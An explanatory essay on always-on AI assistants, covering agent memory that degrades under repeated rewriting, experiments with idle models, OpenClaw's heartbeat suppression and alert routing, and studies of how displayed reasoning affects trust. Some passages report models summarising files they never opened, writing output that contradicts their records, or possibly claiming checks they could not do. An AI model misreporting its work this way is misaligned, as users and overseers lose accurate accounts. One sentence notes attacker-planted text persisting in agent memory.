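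Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call "error reproduction". An agent acts on a mistaken rule, then derives new rules from the record of what it did, and those rules repeat the mistake. Deleting the original rule doesn't necessarily end the cycle, because the records made under its influence remain. Text planted by an attacker could presumably persist in the same way.

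Prompts can encourage a model to store guesses as facts. Lin and colleagues' prompt for sleep-time compute instructs the model to draw every possible conclusion and hypothesis from its memories. If the model is uncertain, it should consider the possibilities and then "state the most likely new facts that would replace the old facts". The model then saves its guess to memory without the doubts it expressed in its reasoning. This does little harm in an arithmetic problem that nobody will look at again, but a personal assistant may rely on the guess for years.

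Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, measured how much repeated rewriting damages a model's notes, under conditions that should have favoured the notes. They chose 19 ARC-AGI-type puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved all 19 without memory. They had it write lessons from the correct solutions and update the lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round it solved only slightly more than half of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the same solutions in a single pass, it still solved every puzzle, so the repeated rewriting caused the loss.

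Stronger models show the same decline, but later. Zhang and colleagues gave four recent models full control over their own notes during a long series of such puzzles, and tested them on 50 other puzzles along the way.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Best accuracy with memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
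| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four improved at first, GPT-5.5 only slightly, and all four then got worse. Only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its starting point.

Zhang and colleagues trace the faults to the way models generalise. Models group experiences that don't belong together, drop the conditions under which a lesson holds (as in the example of the friend who came to tea), and fit their rules too closely to a narrow set of similar cases. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes another problem, "context collapse", in which a model that has to rewrite a large body of notes in full compresses it into a much shorter, less informative summary, and its performance drops sharply.

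The obvious remedy is to keep the original records. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between keeping, deleting and summarising their past cases, the agents mostly kept them, and were twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise every time. Wang and colleagues built an agent that stores only what happened, writes fresh guidance from those records for each task and discards the guidance afterwards. This approach had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations of test environment and model. It can't break the cycle completely, because records made under bad guidance remain in the store.

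Keeping everything also causes problems, because facts change. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. If the tenant moves house, a memory that holds both addresses may be worse than none. The notes therefore need revising, and Anthropic's Pokémon example suggests that keeping the log makes this safer. Claude corrected the bad note by going back to the log, which it couldn't have done if it had kept only the latest version of its notes.

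### Models with nothing to do

Preparing and tidying are still tasks, but Szeider's experiment, described earlier, gave the models no task. Some of them behaved very predictably. GPT-5 and o3 started projects in each of their three runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy in each of its three. Grok 4 did something different each time.

In one o3 run, the model designed an ant-inspired routing algorithm and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it traced through the code in text and found four bugs. In a Gemini run, the model predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator, but it began by rereading its notes about itself.

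Szeider calls the consistency of GPT-5, o3 and Opus deterministic, which is a strong claim to base on three runs of each model. He also set the models' temperature (the degree of randomness in their word choice) at or near zero, which tends to make runs of the same model alike.

He also asked each model to rate all 18 histories for signs of experience, from 1 for none to 10 for something like a human's. GPT-5 gave its own histories a 1, and Gemini gave its own an average of 8.3. The same history could get anything from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it, so the scores are better evidence of how the raters differ than of any experience in the histories. No model asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session, but the models had so few tools that they had little opportunity to do anything alarming.

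Nor could Szeider's models choose to stop, since the program always restarted them.

For *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four folders of realistic public-service records, including a city's participatory budget and a hospital's ward plans. Each folder contained problems that someone on the team should deal with. Ten models could read and write files, run simple programs, or finish. In 1,800 runs, the researchers gave the models an open-ended prompt, such as "Do what you want." In another 600, they asked for a short summary of the files.

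The models read the records in 96.9% of the open-ended runs, but produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. Kozachek and Srivastava classify 80.3% of the runs as idle, meaning that the model wrote no file and continued until it reached the 50-turn limit or ran out of time. The models read at least five of the records and then stopped without writing anything in only 2.7% of runs. Across all the runs, they used more than a quarter of their turns to reread files, which would cost somebody money in a product.

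This experiment is much larger than Szeider's, but it uses a different setup and mostly smaller models. Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in both. In Szeider's runs, it wrote philosophy or experimented on itself. In this one, it was given a folder of records and often read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. Szeider's prompt told the model that it existed in cycles and gave it almost nothing else to work on, so its own nature was the most obvious subject.

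Models can also turn inward when they talk to each other. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) recounts Anthropic's tests, in which two copies of Claude 4 with almost no instructions tended to drift into what researchers call the "spiritual bliss attractor". *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same drift in four models from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their dialogues reached the spiritual stage within the first half and stayed there. Each message in such a dialogue responds to the one before, so a slight lean towards the mystical can build up, whereas an assistant activated by an unread email has something else to respond to.

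Kozachek and Srivastava used folders that changed only when the model changed them, and they warn that agents which respond to events will look less active there than they are. *OpenLife* (2026) supports the warning. It describes agents that ran for long periods on the chat service Discord, among people and other agents. At first the agents were almost entirely reactive. They reacted to each other more as their number grew, but they still started little activity themselves. The researchers later removed instructions that discouraged autonomy and gave the agents an income of $15 a day.

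Free time does not always help a model with later work. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave models up to 100 steps to explore an environment before they learned what the task would be. Many explored little, and when the exploration was shallow or repetitive, they could do worse on the task than if they had not explored at all. An agent that chooses its own tasks may also repeat old ones. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), an agent that did not record a finished task would set itself the same task in the next run.

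### From an empty prompt to a checklist

Consumer products almost never leave a model with nothing to do. Even the overnight session in *GenericAgent* drew on built-in routines. The models that philosophized in Szeider's experiments are therefore a poor guide to what an assistant does overnight. The experiments are more useful for showing what happens when an instruction is vague, such as a prompt to check whether anything needs attention, which leaves nearly everything to the model.

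In 600 further runs, Kozachek and Srivastava used the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." It made hardly any difference for the nine models that had also taken part in the main experiment. They produced something in 19% of runs, compared with 17% under the open-ended prompts. They mentioned at least one of the problems in the records in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. A household assistant that behaved this way would often notice that a landlord's email needs an answer by Friday but would rarely start on a reply.

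The tenth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was the most recent Claude model tested. It worked on a problem in 87% of its runs, but it also wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35% of runs, which no other model did. One model can't establish a trend, but more capable models may make confident mistakes instead of doing nothing, and users may find those mistakes harder to notice.

Giving the models an explicit task changed the result far more than pointing them to the files did. When asked for a summary, the models produced something in 86% of runs but opened the records in only half, so they often wrote about files they had not read. This suggests that a checklist will get an assistant to act, and that the checklist should also list what to read first.

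The models had no way to send anyone a message. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction. If it then wrote no file, the run counted as inaction. With a messaging tool, some of those runs might have ended in a question to the user.

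## Background checks that find nothing, and whether the user sees them

An assistant that checks a mailbox every half hour will usually find nothing new, and its developers have to decide how much of that to show the user. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat polling plan (2025-11-26)* proposes a check that "only notifies users when something matters". The plan came two days after the project's first commit (saved version of the code), which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates to 24 November 2025, when OpenClaw was a WhatsApp relay called Warelay.

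### How OpenClaw removes an empty reply

The model still replies when a check finds nothing, so the software needs a way to recognise that the reply has nothing to report. The plan used the code word HEARTBEAT_OK. The prompt instructed the model to reply with exactly that if nothing needed attention, and to leave it out of any alert. The software then hid replies containing it from the user.

Models don't always follow such an instruction exactly. A model may add an emoji or a friendly sentence to the code word, or write a real alert and put the code word after it. According to the 27 December version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2025), the software discarded any reply that contained HEARTBEAT_OK anywhere. At one point this rule also applied to ordinary conversation, so a user who asked the assistant what HEARTBEAT_OK meant would probably have got no answer.

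OpenClaw's *fix* narrowed the rule so that the code word counted only at the start or end of a reply. The software removed the code word and dropped the rest if 30 characters or fewer remained. In ordinary conversation, it removed the code word from either end and delivered the rest. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) already included the new rule on 2 January. In the tests that came with the change, the software still dropped the word "ALERT" followed by the code word, but it delivered a string of 31 letters.

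Three days later OpenClaw made the limit adjustable, and by July the default had risen from 30 characters to 300. That is enough to suppress a two-sentence explanation of why nothing needs attention, but also a complete alert. Suppose the tenant's assistant replies, "The landlord says the plumber is coming on Thursday at nine. HEARTBEAT_OK". Without the code word, the reply is 60 characters long, so the tenant would not see it under the new default.

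| Version | When the software drops a reply with HEARTBEAT_OK | Does the tenant get the message? |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2025 | Always | No |
| 2 January 2026 | Code word at the start or end, at most 30 other characters | Yes |
| July 2026 | Code word at the start or end, at most 300 other characters by default | No |
| October 2026 | The same, with the 300 fixed | No |

By October, OpenClaw had replaced HEARTBEAT_OK with NO_REPLY in its default prompt, though it still accepts the old marker from users' older custom prompts. Changing the marker doesn't prevent errors, and OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) lists fixes for formatted replies that disappeared because they were next to a silence marker, and for NO_REPLY appearing in messages that users received.

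The model can call a tool instead of replying with the code word. It sets a field called "notify" to true or false and puts any alert in a separate field. If it also replies in text, the tool call overrides the text. This seems clearly better, since the software no longer has to use the length of a reply as a sign of whether it contains news. The model can still set the field wrongly.

### Where an alert goes

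In OpenClaw, once a reply counts as an alert, a separate setting determines where it is sent. In early January, heartbeat alerts went by default to the outside channel the user had used last. Version 2026.2.24 changed the default to "none", according to its release notes, so users had to opt in to outside delivery. The default was still "none" in July. During those months, if a new user hadn't changed the setting, the assistant could find an urgent email and write an alert without sending it to any messaging app.

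The same February release blocked alerts to direct messages, and the next release allowed them again (OpenClaw, 2026). In August, the project restored delivery to the last conversation, then restricted it to the owner in the same release. The last conversation might be a group chat, where the tenant's flatmates would read whatever the assistant had found in her email.

Alerts now go to the owner's direct messages, never to a group, unless the user chooses otherwise. If the software can't identify an owner, it skips the periodic check before calling the model and records the reason. This avoids running a check whose result nobody would get. The first alert sent this way explains the periodic checks and how to keep them internal, so a user may learn that the checks exist only when one finds something.

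### Four ways to treat a null cycle

OpenClaw has three settings for what a heartbeat displays. One sends the empty acknowledgment as a message and is off by default. The other two send alerts and update the interface's status indicators, and both are on by default. A user can change these settings for each channel, for example to get empty acknowledgments on Telegram but only alerts on Slack. If all three are off, OpenClaw doesn't call the model.

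A default OpenClaw installation may reveal a null cycle by accident, because it shows the usual "typing" sign while a heartbeat runs if the messaging app supports it. The tenant could see her assistant start typing at two o'clock and stop without sending anything. Nous Research avoids this in Hermes, which shows no typing sign or progress messages during a heartbeat in a messaging app, and sends nothing if the model returns only a silence marker. But if the model answers a person's message with only that marker, Hermes sends a notice to try again, because someone is waiting for a reply.

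For part of 2026, OpenClaw users could also choose to receive the model's reasoning as a separate message marked "Thinking". This option was available by 13 January, offered "for transparency" and off by default. The July documentation recommended it for seeing why the agent had sent an alert, but warned that it could leak internal detail, especially in group chats. OpenClaw had removed the option by October, and heartbeat reasoning now stays internal.

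Across these products there are four basic designs. They look most different on a day when the program stops working at noon.

| Design | After an ordinary null cycle | If the program stopped at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | The user sees nothing | The user sees nothing |
| Recorded in a log | The user sees an entry if they open the log | The last entry is from noon, if they open the log |
| Quiet status sign | The user sees "Checked at 2:00, nothing new" | The sign still gives noon as the last check |
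| Sent as a message | The user gets a message | The messages stop, and the user has to notice |

A system that checks every 30 minutes and reports every empty result would send up to 48 messages a day, almost all of them identical. The user would probably mute the channel and then miss the real alerts. A log doesn't interrupt anyone, but it helps only users who know it exists and think to open it.

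A status sign is the best default for most household checks. It takes one line, and the user can ignore it until they wonder whether the assistant is still working. It has to include the time of the last completed check, since a green dot that stays green only because it hasn't been updated is worse than no sign. The log can hold the details for users who want them.

A system could also send one summary a day, as a compromise between a log and a message. A summary such as "47 of 48 checks completed, one failed at 3:30 a.m., two alerts sent" takes a few seconds to read and would reveal most long failures by the next day.

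### What silence can mean

If the tenant hears nothing all afternoon, she'll probably assume the landlord hasn't written. But the assistant may have failed to read the mailbox because her sign-in had expired, or it may never have run because her laptop was asleep. It may also have read the landlord's email and classified it as unimportant, or written an alert that never reached her.

The software can easily detect some of these failures. Hermes shows failures and requests for approval even when a heartbeat has nothing else to report. OpenClaw used to have an option to suppress warnings about tool errors during heartbeats, but in the October version those warnings stay on. In both systems, these warnings cover only errors that the software recognises. If the model searches the wrong mail folder and gets an empty list, the tool has worked correctly, so there is no error to report.

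A missed email is even harder to detect. The program runs on time, every tool works, and the model returns NO_REPLY, so the record looks the same as if no important mail had arrived. The only way to find the miss is to check the mailbox again. The user can do this, or a better model can recheck a sample of the runs that returned NO_REPLY.

A check may also be skipped for a good reason, such as quiet hours or an empty checklist. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) made quiet-hours skips appear in the status display. If a heartbeat starts a longer background job and ends without sending an update, OpenClaw records it as skipped because of background work and warns that this "is not an all-clear acknowledgment". The user has to look at the job to learn the result.

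A program that has stopped can't report it, so another program or the user has to notice, and they can only do that if they know when the next check was due. In Hermes, a user can ask how long it is until the next heartbeat. If that time passes and nothing changes, she has some reason to suspect that the checks have stopped.

Showing users that a process is still running is much easier, and designers may be tempted to show nothing more. sysdesign-wiki's *AI thinking heartbeat* quotes Cloudflare on its automated code reviewer. Models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 sometimes thought for so long without output that users assumed the job had hung and cancelled it. Cloudflare then made the program print "Model is thinking..." every 30 seconds, along with the number of seconds since the last output, which almost entirely solved the problem.

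According to the wiki, the line shows users that the process is alive, that they are waiting for the model, and that nothing is wrong yet. Only the first follows, because the supervising program prints the line when no new output has arrived, and would probably print the same words if a model request had got stuck. The line may be enough for a code review, where the user will soon get a result or an error. But a mailbox check normally ends in silence, so the tenant needs to know whether the assistant read her mail, and the line doesn't show that.

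### What an honest record would contain

A useful record of a null cycle can be short. For the tenant's two o'clock check it might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Started 2:00 p.m., finished 2:01 p.m. |
| Sources checked | Gmail inbox, 12 messages received since 1:30 p.m. |
| Sources that failed | Calendar: sign-in expired |
| Result | No message from the landlord found |
| Cost | 20,000 tokens, about 2 cents |
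| Next run | 2:30 p.m. |

The two entries on sources matter most, because "nothing new" could describe a search of the whole mailbox or a search of nothing at all. The entry also gives the period the check covered. If the 1:30 check failed, a 2:00 check that reads only the last half hour will miss an email from 1:15, so the assistant should start from the last successful check. The July version of OpenClaw had a similar rule for timing. It marked a task as done only after the heartbeat had completed its normal reply, so a skipped run didn't count.

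"No message from the landlord found" is deliberately weaker than "the landlord has not written", because the search can establish only the first. If the landlord wrote from his wife's account, the tenant could have missed his message even though the search and the record were both correct.

The software should write as much of this record as possible from its own log of tool calls, because a model's account of its own work is less reliable. The models that Kozachek and Srivastava tested often summarised files they hadn't opened, and a model that does this can also report checking a calendar it couldn't open.

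Even a simple count of checks can mislead. Hermes counts a heartbeat once the agent starts to run, even if the run then fails or the user interrupts it. Nous Research warns that the count doesn't prove the model replied or a message was sent. A display of "48 checks today" based on that count could include several checks that read nothing.

OpenClaw's August release keeps fuller records of its automations. The history shows separately whether a job ran, whether its result reached its destination, and whether the whole request was completed. If the software deliberately withheld a result from the user, the history includes the reason, so the missing result doesn't look like a failed delivery. The history can also show how long the run took, how many tokens it used and, if it failed, why.

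OpenClaw lists no field for the sources the model read, although a user could probably find them in the run's transcript. When ordinary code checks a condition, the software records the check and whether there was a match, but it doesn't create a run for every check that found nothing. That seems sensible, since a condition checked every 30 seconds, the shortest interval allowed, would otherwise add 2,880 runs a day to the history.

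If a user has set up a route for failure alerts, the release by default sends one after two failures in a row, with at least an hour between alerts. It also turns off a recurring job after ten failures in a row and provides instructions for turning it back on. For a job that runs every half hour, the tenth failure comes four and a half hours after the first. Neither safeguard catches a job that completes normally but misses the landlord's email every time, because each run counts as a success.

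### When an interruption is worth it

If an assistant reported every possible problem, its user would soon stop reading the reports. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, describes a way to decide when a program should step in. His example was LookOut, which read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. It estimated the probability that the user wanted this help and compared the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing.

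The same calculation works for alerts. Let p be the probability, given what the model has read, that there is something the user would want to know. Let B be the benefit of telling them when there is, compared with staying silent. Let C be the cost of interrupting them when there isn't. An alert has a positive expected value when

pB > (1 − p)C,

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C).

If news of the plumber helps the tenant ten times as much as a needless interruption bothers her, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the assistant should alert her even when it is only 10% sure. If the possible news is a discount on garden furniture, which helps her only a quarter as much as a needless interruption bothers her, the assistant should be at least 80% sure. C also changes during the day, and is higher at three in the morning or during a job interview.

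Horvitz also allowed a third option: LookOut acted by itself when it was confident enough, and in the middle range it asked the user first. A daily summary gives background checks a similar middle option. Suppose an immediate alert has a benefit of 10 if the problem is real and a harm of 4 if it isn't. A line in the evening summary has a benefit of only 5, because the news comes later, but a harm of only 0.5. Without a summary, the assistant should interrupt when p, the probability that the problem is real, is above 29%. With a summary, it should include problems between 9% and 41% there and interrupt only above 41%, so the user hears about more possible problems and gets fewer interruptions.

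In OpenClaw, this threshold depends on the model's judgment rather than a numeric setting. The default prompt instructs the model to return NO_REPLY if nothing "needs attention", without defining the phrase. Two models with the same prompt may apply very different thresholds, so switching to a cheaper model for heartbeats could change how often the user gets an alert. A user can partly correct this by writing examples of what should and shouldn't trigger one.

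### How well models judge, and what a small error rate does

There is little evidence on how well models make this judgment, and much of it concerns older models. *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, preprint 2024, conference paper 2025) tested how well models could predict from a user's recent computer activity whether to offer help. A separate model, trained on people's decisions to accept or reject such offers, judged the predictions. The best system, which the researchers had trained for this task, had an F1 score of 66.5%. F1 combines the share of offers that were right with the share of times the user needed help and the system offered it. An assistant that offered help every time it was needed, but was wrong in half of its offers, would score about the same.

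*Beyond Reactivity* (2025), by Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, tested whether models could search for a problem that nobody had pointed out, identify it and carry out a suitable response. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did best, each succeeding in 40% of cases. Today's models would presumably do better. Kozachek and Srivastava's experiments measure only whether models notice problems, not whether they would have interrupted anyone.

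Even an assistant far more accurate than these would send many unnecessary alerts, because there is usually nothing to find. It might run 48 checks a day, three of which coincide with a real event. If it catches 90% of the events, it sends an average of 2.7 true alerts a day. If it also raises a false alert in 5% of the other 45 checks, it sends an average of 2.25 false ones. It would then make the correct decision in nearly 95% of checks, but only about 55% of its alerts would be right.

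The share depends heavily on how often real events occur. The table assumes the same 48 checks a day and 90% catch rate.

| Real events | False alerts per empty check | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a day | 10% | 2.7 a day | 4.5 a day | 38% |
| 3 a day | 5% | 2.7 a day | 2.25 a day | 55% |
| 3 a day | 1% | 2.7 a day | 0.45 a day | 86% |
| 3 a week | 5% | 2.7 a week | 16.65 a week | 14% |
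| 3 a week | 1% | 2.7 a week | 3.33 a week | 45% |

An assistant that seems useful in a busy week can therefore become a nuisance in a quiet one, even if its accuracy stays the same. Whether the alerts are worth having still depends on B and C. With three events a day and a 5% false-alert rate, the alerts do at least as much good as harm on average if the benefit of a true alert is at least 0.83 times the harm of a false one. With three events a week, the benefit has to be more than six times the harm.

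These figures assume that each check is independent and that the assistant has one chance to catch each event. In practice, an unread email from the landlord will still be there half an hour later, which gives the assistant another chance. A misleading newsletter may also set off the same false alert several times, unless the assistant records what it has already reported.

Silence looks much more reliable in the same example. On average, 43.05 checks a day end without an alert, and only 0.3 of them, or about 0.7%, miss a real event. If a check never ran, the chance that it would have met a real event is 3 in 48, or 6.25%. The tenant sees the same empty screen in both cases, but an event is about nine times as likely to have gone unreported if the check never ran.

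Reducing false alerts makes it harder to tell whether a silent assistant has found nothing or stopped running. On a day with no real events, an assistant with a 5% false-alert rate sends no alerts only 8.5% of the time. If the program is down for the whole day on one day in a hundred, an uneventful day without alerts has about an 11% chance of being one of those days. Cutting the false-alert rate to 0.5% makes 79% of uneventful days silent and lowers that chance to 1.3%. The false alerts were annoying, but the tenant could tell from them that the program was still working. Without them, she needs to see the time of the last completed check.

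## What displayed thinking tells users and how they respond to it

The time of the last completed check is about the least an assistant can show of its background work. It could also show what the model did during the check, or what it wrote while deciding that nothing needed attention. Many products already show similar information while a user waits for an answer, and the experiments on how people respond to it were done in that setting.

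### Four kinds of display

Suppose the tenant asks which of three plumbers to hire, and the assistant takes 20 seconds to answer. During that time, it could show the model's reasoning word for word. It could show a summary of that reasoning, usually also written by a model. It could list actions, such as "searched for reviews" and "opened two websites". Or it could show an animation, such as pulsing dots, which carries no information about the work.

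Cloudscape's *Thinking* (2026), a page in Amazon Web Services' guidelines for interface designers, reserves the label "Thinking" for extra reasoning before a response. Under the guidelines, designers should not use it as an ordinary loading sign, and should display an agent's steps separately. In a product that follows these rules, the label means the model is doing extra reasoning, but users can't tell which products follow them.

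Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of a model's reasoning rather than the raw text. Users can, however, read DeepSeek R1's raw reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May OpenAI gave programmers summaries and a count of the reasoning tokens. Anthropic could give them the full text or a summary, but left the reasoning out by default for its Fable and Mythos models. The same model may therefore show its reasoning in one app but not in another.

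Products also differ in how they show actions. *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026) describes Cursor, a programming tool, as working almost silently and giving details on demand. Manus narrates every step, while Perplexity previews its steps but does not show intermediate results.

### Showing effort while people wait

The best-known evidence that visible work pleases people predates today's chatbots. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) had 266 people look for a flight on a simulated travel site. Everyone got the same results, some immediately and the rest after waiting between 10 and 60 seconds with a progress bar. Some of those who waited also saw a changing list of the sites the service was "searching" and the fares it was "finding". On a seven-point scale, people who saw the list rated the service's value at 5.36 on average, compared with 4.96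 for people who saw only the bar, a difference of slightly less than half a standard deviation.

The search was a simulation. The program showed the same number of sites and fares whether the wait lasted ten seconds or a minute.

Another 118 people tried two competing sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. When the slow site displayed its search, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a minute. When it showed only a progress bar, those shares were 42% and 23%.

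Buell and Norton's third experiment tested whether the list simply informed people that the site does a lot of work. Some participants saw the names of about 100 sites before a 30-second wait with a plain progress bar. They guessed that the service had searched more sites than people who watched the search did (53 against 28), but rated it lower (4.49 against 5.13). Buell and Norton conclude that visible effort makes people feel grateful, which raises their opinion of the service. In a fourth experiment, with 116 people, ratings did not differ significantly between a search of three sites and a search of 36.

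The effect reversed when the results were bad. In the last experiment, 280 people used a mock dating site that gave everyone a match with a compatibility score of 96.4%. The matches differed only in their photographs. After a 15-second wait, people who got an attractive match rated the service at 4.06 if they had watched it search and 3.05 if they had not. With an unattractive match, the ratings were 2.47 for those who had watched and 3.23 for those who had not.

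Kirmayr and colleagues at the University of Augsburg, BMW and LMU Munich tested progress updates from an in-car assistant. In a mock-up car, 45 people from a car company each gave the assistant eight requests, half of them while keeping a simulated car in its lane. One request was to drive to a contact whose address was in an email and to add a charging stop if the battery would run low. One version of the assistant reported each step as it went, starting after five seconds. The other showed that it was planning and then said nothing until the 33rd second. Both versions took 45 seconds to complete the request.

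Kirmayr and colleagues found that people rated an assistant's speed at about 5.1 out of 7 when it gave updates and 3.9 when it didn't, an effect of 1.01 standard deviations. User experience improved by 0.54 and trust by 0.38. Task load fell by 0.26, mainly because people were less frustrated, though the researchers had expected it to rise because updates interrupt. But the assistant was a prototype that played scripted replies on a fixed timetable and never made a mistake, so the study didn't test whether people would still trust it more after an error.

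### Displayed reasoning and trust

Updates such as "I have found the address" contain useful information. Displayed reasoning may not, but it can still change what people think of the system.

*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had upset them. Two of the three groups saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds before the reply, which emphasised empathy for one group and expertise for the other. GPT-4o wrote the panel text from a separate prompt that asked for a statement of the chatbot's values and intentions. The prompt for the advice was identical in all three groups, so the "thinking" was not the reasoning behind the advice.

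The empathetic panel raised perceived empathy from 45.8 to 55.6 on a 100-point scale, and the expert panel raised ratings of understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6. Each gain is a little under 0.4 standard deviations. Ratings of competence and people's wish to use the chatbot again did not change significantly. The five-second pause may explain part of the effect, since only the groups with a panel had it.

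Palod and colleagues measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, which is more useful than measuring reported trust. They divided 125 high-school graduates into five groups of 25 and gave them difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

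| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Explanation in favour of the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people raw reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 percentage points compared with showing nothing, and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that raw reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are right. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of both, and its four-point increase for wrong answers amounts to about four judgments, since each group made about 100 judgments of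 wrong answers.

The study's stronger finding is that participants judged answers less accurately when they called the raw reasoning helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers in the unhelpful cases were wrong, so muddled reasoning may be a useful warning that a neat summary could remove. Participants also rated the one-sided explanation, which another model wrote afterward, as helpful more often than the raw reasoning (83% against 56.5%).

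Readers may not examine displayed reasoning closely. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, inserted omissions, contradictions and invented details into models' reasoning about moral situations and showed it to 800 people. Participants tended to trust the flawed reasoning when they agreed with its conclusion. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors, though it hardly changed how much trust they reported.

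A display can also lower trust. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows each claim in an answer about academic papers next to the evidence for it. The 26 participants trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface, by 0.44 standard deviations. They did not rely on it significantly less, though some lacked time to edit its answers.

### From a short wait to an idle afternoon

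All these people were waiting for an answer or judging one. But the tenant isn't waiting for a check that runs in the background at two o'clock, and probably isn't looking. The largest effect in the car study was on perceived speed, and that effect has no obvious counterpart in background work. It was also strongest for long requests when people had nothing else to do.

The experiments were also short, whereas a heartbeat continues for as long as the user keeps it. The benefit of showing the search began to decline after 30 seconds in Buell and Norton's travel experiment and after 15 on the dating site. In interviews after the car study, people said they would want detailed updates from a new assistant, fewer once it had proved reliable, and more detail again for unfamiliar, ambiguous or risky tasks. They were predicting their own preferences after an hour in a mock-up, but this pattern seems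 a sensible starting point for background work.

The dating experiment may matter most for null cycles. An assistant that displays a long, careful search and then reports that the landlord hasn't written could annoy the tenant more than one that hid the search. Or she may not see the empty result as a failure, because the assistant can't make the landlord write. I know of no experiment that separates the two reactions.

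Gratitude might not carry over either, because the travel site was doing what people had just asked it to do. Someone who sees an assistant working through her email unasked, and using up her monthly allowance, may feel differently. But people's indifference to the real amount of work probably does carry over, because an absent user has even less chance to compare the display with the work actually done.

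### The case for thinking in view

In a position paper on "thoughtful" AI, Liu and colleagues call for systems that keep processing while the user is silent and show the user some of that processing. Their main argument is that if an assistant shows its tentative assumptions, the user can correct a misunderstanding before the assistant builds on it. They compare this to a brainstorming session, in which people sketch half-formed ideas on a whiteboard and others correct them at once.

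The argument has some force for background work. Suppose the tenant's assistant spends the evening arranging the boiler repair on the assumption that she is at home on Thursdays. If she sees that assumption at seven o'clock, she can correct it with one tap instead of finding it in the finished plan the next morning, when the assistant would have to start again.

Liu and colleagues propose ThinkaloudLM, an interface that shows users key points and possible directions while the model is still working and lets them refine, select or discard these. Their design study was still under way when they wrote the paper, which reports no results from it.

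*Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents Inner Thoughts, a framework for unspoken thoughts in conversation. The researchers asked 24 people why they had spoken or kept quiet in online group chats. From the answers, they derived ten criteria, such as relevance, that the model uses to score how strongly it is "motivated" to voice each thought. If anyone may speak next, the model voices its highest-scoring thought, provided the score reaches a threshold. If it is someone else's turn, the model interrupts only when the score is above another threshold. Otherwise it usually stays silent, so it can think without saying anything.

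The paper's headline result is that people preferred Inner Thoughts 82% of the time. Ten people each watched, but did not join, five pairs of simulated chats among AI characters, so the 82% represents 41 of 50 choices. In one chat of each pair, the characters used Inner Thoughts. In the other, a model predicted who would speak next, and that character replied from a fixed persona.

Twelve other people talked to a system of this kind, in groups of two people and a chatbot called Swimmy. They tried three versions, which differed in how readily they spoke. Six people liked the moderately active version best, four preferred the one that talked non-stop, and two preferred the most selective one, which seven people ranked last. All three versions used Inner Thoughts, so the study can't show whether the thoughts improved anything. The conversations were also small talk about hobbies and weekends,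 where staying quiet seems rude in a way that checking a mailbox without reporting anything does not.

Neither study tested the effect of showing the thoughts to users. The thoughts are hidden by design, and the ratings concern what the characters said aloud. The researchers' test website shows each thought as a bubble with a score, and its user can delete a thought or make the character say it. This is close to the position paper's proposal, but the study didn't measure how it affected anyone.

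### Distraction, trust and the impression of an inner life

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that constant thoughts could raise privacy concerns and overwhelm or interrupt users. In the car study, some people wanted a single summary while they listened to music, some thought intermediate steps would be tiring with a passenger in the car, and several asked for a way to mute the assistant. Five seconds of "thinking" irritated one of Cox and colleagues' participants.

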